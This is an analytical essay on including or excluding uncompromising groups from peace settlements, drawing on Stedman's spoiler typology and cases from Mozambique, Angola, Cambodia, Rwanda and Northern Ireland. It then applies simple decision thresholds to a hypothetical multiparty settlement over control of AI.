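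Assistants sometimes contradict what users seem to believe. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and researchers asked popular chatbots 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. One was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots corrected the false stories about three-quarters of the time. But these were single questions about recent events, which a chatbot can check against news reports. An assistant can't check a user's religious beliefs that way, and a user who has discussed his religion with it for months may switch to another assistant if it contradicts him.

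## Whether inclusion moderates uncompromising groups

Argument seldom changes what convinced people ultimately want, but years of sharing power with opponents might, as might years of those opponents refusing to deal with them. Governments and mediators have tried both in peace processes and party politics, and many attempts failed. Walter reports in *Committing to Peace* that only a third of negotiations to end civil wars between 1940 and 1992 led to a settlement that the parties carried out. Fighters almost always went back to war unless an outside power enforced or verified the terms.

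### Limited, greedy and total spoilers

Some leaders and parties use violence to undermine a peace agreement because they think it threatens their power, worldview or interests. In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (2000, first published in 1997), Stedman calls them spoilers and sorts them mainly by what they want.

A limited spoiler wants something specific, such as safety for its followers, redress for a grievance or a share of power. It may refuse to bargain over this demand and accept heavy losses for it, but the other parties may be able to meet the demand. A total spoiler wants all the power, often in order to remake society, and nothing will change its aims. A greedy spoiler adjusts how much it wants according to what it expects to lose by taking more. Monks who would fight to the death for one valley are limited spoilers under this scheme, although their commitment to the valley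 is absolute.

Stedman recommends inducement for limited spoilers, which means meeting their demands for protection, benefits or recognition if the other parties can accept them. For greedy spoilers he recommends socialisation, in which outsiders set rules of acceptable conduct, argue for them, and reward or punish the spoiler according to how it behaves. He recommends coercion for total spoilers, because concessions only strengthen them. Outsiders can defeat a total spoiler by force, or go ahead without it while protecting everyone else. He calls the second option the "departing train", because the spoiler can still join but can't stop the process.

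### Mozambique and Angola

Mozambique's rebel movement RENAMO killed civilians indiscriminately and forced children to fight, which earned it the name "Khmer Rouge of Africa". It signed a peace agreement with the government in October 1992, then stalled on disarming and boycotted the peace process for three months. The UN's envoy, Aldo Ajello, had $15 million from Italy to help RENAMO become a political party, and he released the money as RENAMO met its obligations. RENAMO's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, badly wanted to be treated as a legitimate politician, and neighbouring leaders overcame their distaste and received him as one. When he tried to boycott the 1994 election, Zimbabwe and South Africa warned him that they would not accept any obstruction. RENAMO lost the election and took its seats in parliament.

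Stedman counts this as a success for inducement, backed by socialisation and a threat. The peace held for just over twenty years, but some RENAMO fighters took up arms again in 2013, and the two sides had to sign a new agreement in 2019.

Inducement failed to keep the peace in Angola. The rebel movement UNITA made peace with the government in 1991, and both sides rejected power-sharing because each expected to win the coming election. UNITA kept its army disciplined, while the government's army suffered from desertion and drunkenness. In September 1992 UNITA lost the parliamentary vote by about five to three, and its leader, Jonas Savimbi, went back to war. The United States responded by pressing the winners to share power with him. This convinced him that other countries would probably let him fight on, and about 300,000 people died in the renewed war.

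In Stedman's view, Dhlakama wanted recognition, while Savimbi thought he had a right to rule all of Angola. But UNITA could also pay for a war with diamonds, while RENAMO had no comparable income and depended on what the UN and its partners offered. We can't tell from two cases which difference mattered more. A party with its own computing facilities and a leading AI model would have its own resources, as UNITA did, whatever its leader wanted.

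Stedman also suggests that a party can change type when its leader changes. UNITA later fit this pattern. It made peace within weeks of Savimbi's death in battle in 2002 and has contested elections since. The parties to a settlement over AI could not count on a difficult leader eventually dying if life extension let him rule indefinitely.

### Going ahead without a party

The Khmer Rouge signed Cambodia's peace agreement in 1991, along with three rival factions. It then refused to disarm, demanding that the UN dismantle the existing government's administration and remove the country's ethnic Vietnamese. The UN's envoy, Yasushi Akashi, rejected both demands but let the Khmer Rouge know it could still rejoin the peace process. The UN moved its peacekeepers to protect the coming election, and even China and Thailand, which had helped the Khmer Rouge, supported holding it. Cambodians voted in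 May 1993 without the Khmer Rouge taking part. The group split in 1996 and had almost ceased to exist a few years later.

The same strategy made the UN depend on Hun Sen's party, which ran the existing government. The party's police beat and murdered opponents during the campaign, but it still lost the election. It then organised riots and threatened secession until the UN accepted a coalition that gave it more power than its votes justified. In July 1997 its forces attacked its coalition partner, killed some of that party's officials and drove its leader into exile. Hun Sen remained prime minister until 2023, when his son succeeded him. Stedman classes Hun Sen's party as greedy. It was less ideological than the fanatics outsiders worried about, and it used its place in the settlement to take over.

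In Rwanda, the parties to the peace agreement excluded the extremists but did not protect themselves from them. The government and a mostly Tutsi rebel force agreed in August 1993 to share power. The rebels vetoed any role for the CDR, a party of Hutu extremists who rejected the deal. The UN sent a smaller force than the two sides had agreed on, and in January 1994 its commander reported that militias were training to commit genocide. The UN then threatened to withdraw unless everyone carried out the agreement. The threat put pressure on the president, who promised on 6 April to comply, but it also showed the extremists that the UN might soon leave. Attackers killed the president that night, and over the next three months the extremists and their militias killed more than 800,000 people.

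The United States and France had wanted the CDR in the peace process. Stedman doubts that any compromise would have satisfied it, and thinks that only a larger and more active force might have prevented the genocide. Krasner and Eikenberry (2018), in *Conclusion*, the last essay in a series on civil wars, similarly write that dealing with irreconcilable groups often requires military victory or partition. But a bad agreement can also turn ordinary opponents into spoilers. According to an article summarised in GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers*, imposed or ill-conceived peace processes can encourage spoiling.

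### Why total spoilers are hard to recognise

Stedman's advice is useful only if the other parties know which type they face, and the people in his cases often guessed wrong. Until late summer 1992, American and UN officials worried more about Angola's government rejecting an election defeat than about Savimbi doing so. Some experts on Cambodia believed that the Khmer Rouge had a moderate wing that wanted peace. Veteran observers of Mozambique doubted that Dhlakama's aims were limited.

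A party that signs an agreement but keeps its weapons may fear an attack, want a better deal or be preparing to seize power. Even a total spoiler has good reason to sign if signing gives it time to grow stronger. Suppose the other parties think there is a 20% chance that a party is a total spoiler. The table shows how three observations should change that estimate under Bayes's rule, using invented figures for how often each kind of party would act in each of these ways.

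| What the party does | How often a total spoiler would do it | How often another party would do it | New chance that it is a total spoiler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signs the agreement | 95% | 90% | 21% |
| Delays disarming | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Lets inspectors destroy most of its weapons | 5% | 50% | 2% |

Promises and delays reveal little because both kinds of party make them. Giving up weapons reveals much more, since a party planning to fight would need them. But half of the harmless parties in this example would also keep their weapons out of fear, so requiring disarmament for entry would exclude many parties that could have made peace.

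The people who have to judge may also prefer not to see the problem. The United States had armed Savimbi for years, and many officials in Washington accepted his version of events. Mediators who have spent years on an agreement tend to believe the parties still want it. The companies and governments behind a settlement over AI would have invested at least as much in it and could make the same mistake.

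Some spoilers are hard to classify even in hindsight. Stedman calls Savimbi greedy, but he also writes that Savimbi's personality led him to see the conflict in all-or-nothing terms, which is how Stedman describes a total spoiler. Stedman studied only five cases and considers his findings provisional. *Spoiling the Peace or Seeking the Spoils?*, a dissertation on civil wars, relies less on fixed types and argues that a group's incentive to wreck a peace process depends on its capabilities and opportunities at each stage. If that is right, the parties to an AI settlement should worry less about each other's characters and more about what each could do to wreck the settlement.

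### Northern Ireland

Stedman thought it was too early to judge Northern Ireland, where the peace process later brought two uncompromising parties into the same government. Unionists, who are mostly Protestant, want the region to stay in the United Kingdom. Nationalists, who are mostly Catholic, want it to join the Republic of Ireland. About 3,500 people died in the conflict between the late 1960s and 1998.

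Moderates from both communities formed a joint government in January 1974. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), led by the Protestant preacher Ian Paisley, refused to share power with nationalists. Sinn Féin, the political wing of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), rejected any government under British rule. The moderates couldn't sustain their agreement against this opposition. The IRA kept up its attacks, and in May a general strike by unionist workers brought the government down after less than five months.

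In the 1990s the British and Irish governments opened talks to any party that had an electoral mandate and committed itself to peaceful methods. Sinn Féin joined in September 1997, after the IRA renewed its ceasefire, and the DUP walked out. When the police blamed the IRA for two killings in February 1998, the governments expelled Sinn Féin for a few weeks and then let it return.

The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 didn't ask either side to give up its final goal. Northern Ireland would stay in the United Kingdom until a majority of its people voted to leave, and Ireland dropped its constitutional claim to the territory. Several other terms protected each community from the other:

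- A first minister and a deputy first minister hold equal powers, and neither can stay in office without the other.
- Parties receive ministries in proportion to their seats.
- Important votes in the assembly need support from both communities. One route is 60% of all members voting, including at least 40% of unionists and 40% of nationalists.
- Britain would release paramilitary prisoners within two years if their organisations kept to a ceasefire, and an independent commission would propose reforms to the police.

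About 71% of voters in Northern Ireland approved the agreement. The DUP campaigned against it but still took the ministries it was entitled to, while refusing to attend cabinet meetings with Sinn Féin.

The agreement was weakest on weapons, because the parties promised only to use their influence to achieve disarmament within two years. The new government took office in December 1999, and Britain suspended it ten weeks later because the IRA had not begun to disarm. Britain suspended it again in October 2002, after the police alleged that the IRA was running a spy ring at the seat of government. This suspension lasted more than four years. Meanwhile, in the 2003 election, the DUP and Sinn Féin overtook the moderate parties that had done most to negotiate the deal.

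The IRA finally gave up its weapons in 2005, under international inspection. Sinn Féin agreed in January 2007 to support the police, and that May Paisley became first minister with Martin McGuinness, a former IRA commander, as his deputy. The two got on well enough for newspapers to call them the "Chuckle Brothers". But either side can bring down the government. Sinn Féin did so in 2017 and the DUP in 2022, leaving Northern Ireland without a government for about five of the seven years from January 2017.

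Small groups outside the agreement kept killing people, including an IRA splinter group that murdered 29 in Omagh in August 1998. But the main armed organisations didn't return to war, and the DUP and Sinn Féin now argue over budgets and trade rules, though neither has changed its final goal. Inclusion was not the only cause. The IRA and the British army had fought to a stalemate, and the British and Irish governments backed the agreement, with American help. The rival parties also never had to settle permanently whether Northern Ireland would stay in the United Kingdom, which was the hardest question. If a vote on leaving fails, the government can hold another after seven years.

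### Whether taking part changes behaviour or belief

According to political science's inclusion–moderation hypothesis, competitive politics makes radical groups more moderate. *Can Islamists Become Moderates?* (Schwedler, 2011) reviews research that tests this hypothesis on Islamist movements. The studies largely agree that Islamist groups change their behaviour when governments open up elections, adapting their tactics and public language to take advantage. European socialist and Catholic parties had done the same long before, entering politics in the hope of quick gains and then compromising on their original aims.

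The evidence on belief is more mixed. In Jordan, the Islamic Action Front joined secular parties in an opposition committee, but many of the party's members would not discuss anything they thought Islamic law had already settled. In her 2006 book *Faith in moderation*, Schwedler compared this party with Yemen's Islah. She counted a party as more moderate if its worldview had become more open and tolerant of alternatives. By that test, only the Jordanian party moderated, although both took part in elections.

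She argues that the difference came from inside the parties. The Jordanian Islamists held long debates about whether Islam could justify pluralist politics, voted on their positions, and expected the losers to accept the result. By the mid-1990s they were working routinely with leftists and liberals. Islah was more divided and never had such a debate. If she is right, including an uncompromising church or movement in a settlement over AI will change its beliefs only when its members find reasons in their own creed to share power.

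A party can also look more moderate without anyone in it changing their mind. Its moderate members may win an internal struggle, or become more visible because other parties prefer to deal with them. Gunes Murat Tezcur, who studied Islamists in Turkey and Iran, suspects that inclusion mostly rewards people who have already abandoned radical views. Researchers may overestimate how moderate a party is because they tend to interview leaders in capital cities, who are often more liberal than members elsewhere.

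Taking part in government doesn't always change behaviour either. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Dilemma of “Normalization”* notes that Hezbollah became a regular member of Lebanon's coalition governments while keeping its own army.

Exclusion has had equally varied results. In Turkey, the army and the courts repeatedly removed Islamists from power. In 2001, former members of two banned parties founded a new party that presented itself as conservative and democratic. Schwedler described Turkey as an apparent case of exclusion leading to moderation. Since then, the party's government has jailed many opponents, including the mayor of Istanbul in 2025, so its leaders became more moderate about religion but not more willing to lose power.

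Algeria's army cancelled an election in January 1992 because the Islamic Salvation Front was about to win it, and the civil war that followed killed more than 100,000 people. Omar Ashour, whose book Schwedler reviews, found that the Front's fighters later gave up violence, another armed group tried to and failed, and a third became more radical. Ashour thinks groups that give up violence need some combination of repression, rewards, contact with outsiders and a leader whose religious authority the fighters respect. The generals said they feared the Front would not give up power if it lost a later election, and nobody can know whether they were right.

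### Isolating and banning parties

Anti-immigration parties entered government in Italy and Austria, while the established parties of France and Belgium agreed never to work with them (van Spanje and van der Brug 2009, *Being Intolerant of the Intolerant*). Van Spanje's *Parties beyond the pale* examines 31 anti-immigration parties to explain the difference, and finds that size and ideology were major factors. Other parties tended to isolate an anti-immigration party if they didn't need its help, and even more so if they could convincingly call its views unacceptable.

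The effects of isolation are hard to measure because the isolated parties already differed from the rest. Their later election results vary widely, according to *Does ostracism affect party support?* (van Spanje and Weber, 2019). A summary by the City University of New York, where Weber works, says they argue that isolation makes a party lose votes if like-minded voters think it could advance their policies in a coalition. For example, a voter who wants less immigration may leave a party that will never govern, but a voter who mainly wants to annoy the other parties has no such reason to leave.

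Isolating a party seems to work better when established parties also adopt some of its policies. Van Spanje's *The Parroting the Pariah Effect* finds, from experiments and other data on individual voters, that this combination reduces the isolated party's support on average, and that the voters who leave are those who care about policy. The equivalent in a settlement over AI would be to protect what a movement's followers value, such as their holy places, while denying its leaders control. But these studies measure only votes, so they don't show whether isolation made a party's leaders more moderate or more dangerous.

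Bans have also had mixed results. In 2004 Belgian courts found organisations linked to the Flemish party Vlaams Blok guilty of racism. The party dissolved itself, returned as Vlaams Belang with a softer programme, and won almost 23% of the vote in the 2024 Flemish election. Spain's Supreme Court banned the Basque party Batasuna in 2003 for its ties to the armed group ETA. ETA ended its campaign in 2011, and the next year Spain's Constitutional Court legalised a successor party that rejected violence. The ban gave Basque separatists a reason to break with ETA, but arrests had also badly weakened ETA, so it is hard to say how much the ban achieved.

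Wrongly including a party can do far more harm than anything these studies measure. In January 1933 conservative politicians persuaded Germany's president to make Hitler chancellor. Only two other Nazis joined the cabinet, and the conservatives expected to keep the party under control. But one of the two Nazi ministers, Hermann Göring, gained command of the police in Prussia, Germany's largest state. Within two months the government had suspended civil liberties, arrested communist deputies and obtained a law that let the cabinet legislate without parliament. By July the Nazis were the only legal party. Their share of the vote had fallen from 37% to 33% between the two parliamentary elections of 1932, so keeping them out a little longer might have worked.

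### How far these cases apply to AI

Most of these decisions could be revised. Northern Ireland's governments expelled Sinn Féin and readmitted it within weeks, and voters can remove a coalition that turns out badly. A settlement that fixed AI's values might be impossible to revise.

To see how much this matters, let t be the chance that a party is a total spoiler. Suppose the others lose L if they include a total spoiler and F if they exclude a party that would have cooperated. Including it is the better choice when tL is less than (1 − t)F, which means when

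t < F/(F + L)

If wrongly including a party is as bad as wrongly excluding one, the others should include any party that is more likely than not to cooperate. If including a total spoiler is 19 times as bad as excluding a party that would cooperate, because the spoiler could take control forever, they should exclude any party with more than a 5% chance of being a total spoiler. By this standard, they would have excluded both RENAMO and Sinn Féin.

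But a wrongful exclusion might be just as permanent, or might provoke a war. If F also becomes 19 times as large, the threshold goes back to 50%. So irreversibility makes both mistakes worse and doesn't by itself favour exclusion.

The parties could reduce the harm from both mistakes by deciding in stages. They might begin by sharing control over one kind of AI system for two years, and extend the arrangement only if everyone had allowed inspections and kept to the rules. If a total spoiler could do only a tenth as much damage in the first stage, and excluding a cooperative party did as much harm as before, the threshold would rise from 5% to about 34%. An excluded party could also apply again at the next stage, which would give it a reason to behave well in the meantime.

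Stages would expose impatient spoilers but not patient ones. If a patient party that wants sole control had a 5% chance of seizing it during the first stage, 20% during the second and 60% during the third, it would cooperate fully until the third. The parties would therefore have to ensure that no stage gave anyone a good chance of taking over, even after years of good behaviour. Time between stages can also help a spoiler, as it helped UNITA keep its army intact while its opponent's fell apart.

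Enforcement would be harder than in most of these cases. Peacemakers in Mozambique and Northern Ireland could call on governments with more money or military power than the groups they were dealing with. If the parties to an AI settlement included the world's most powerful governments and companies, there would be no stronger outsider to call on, and the parties would have to rely on inspections and on each other.

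The parties to a settlement over AI might also have little time. Nine years passed between the Good Friday Agreement and the day Paisley and McGuinness took office together. If one party's AI systems became far more capable than the others' during the first stage of a settlement, that party might no longer need the others' consent for the second stage.
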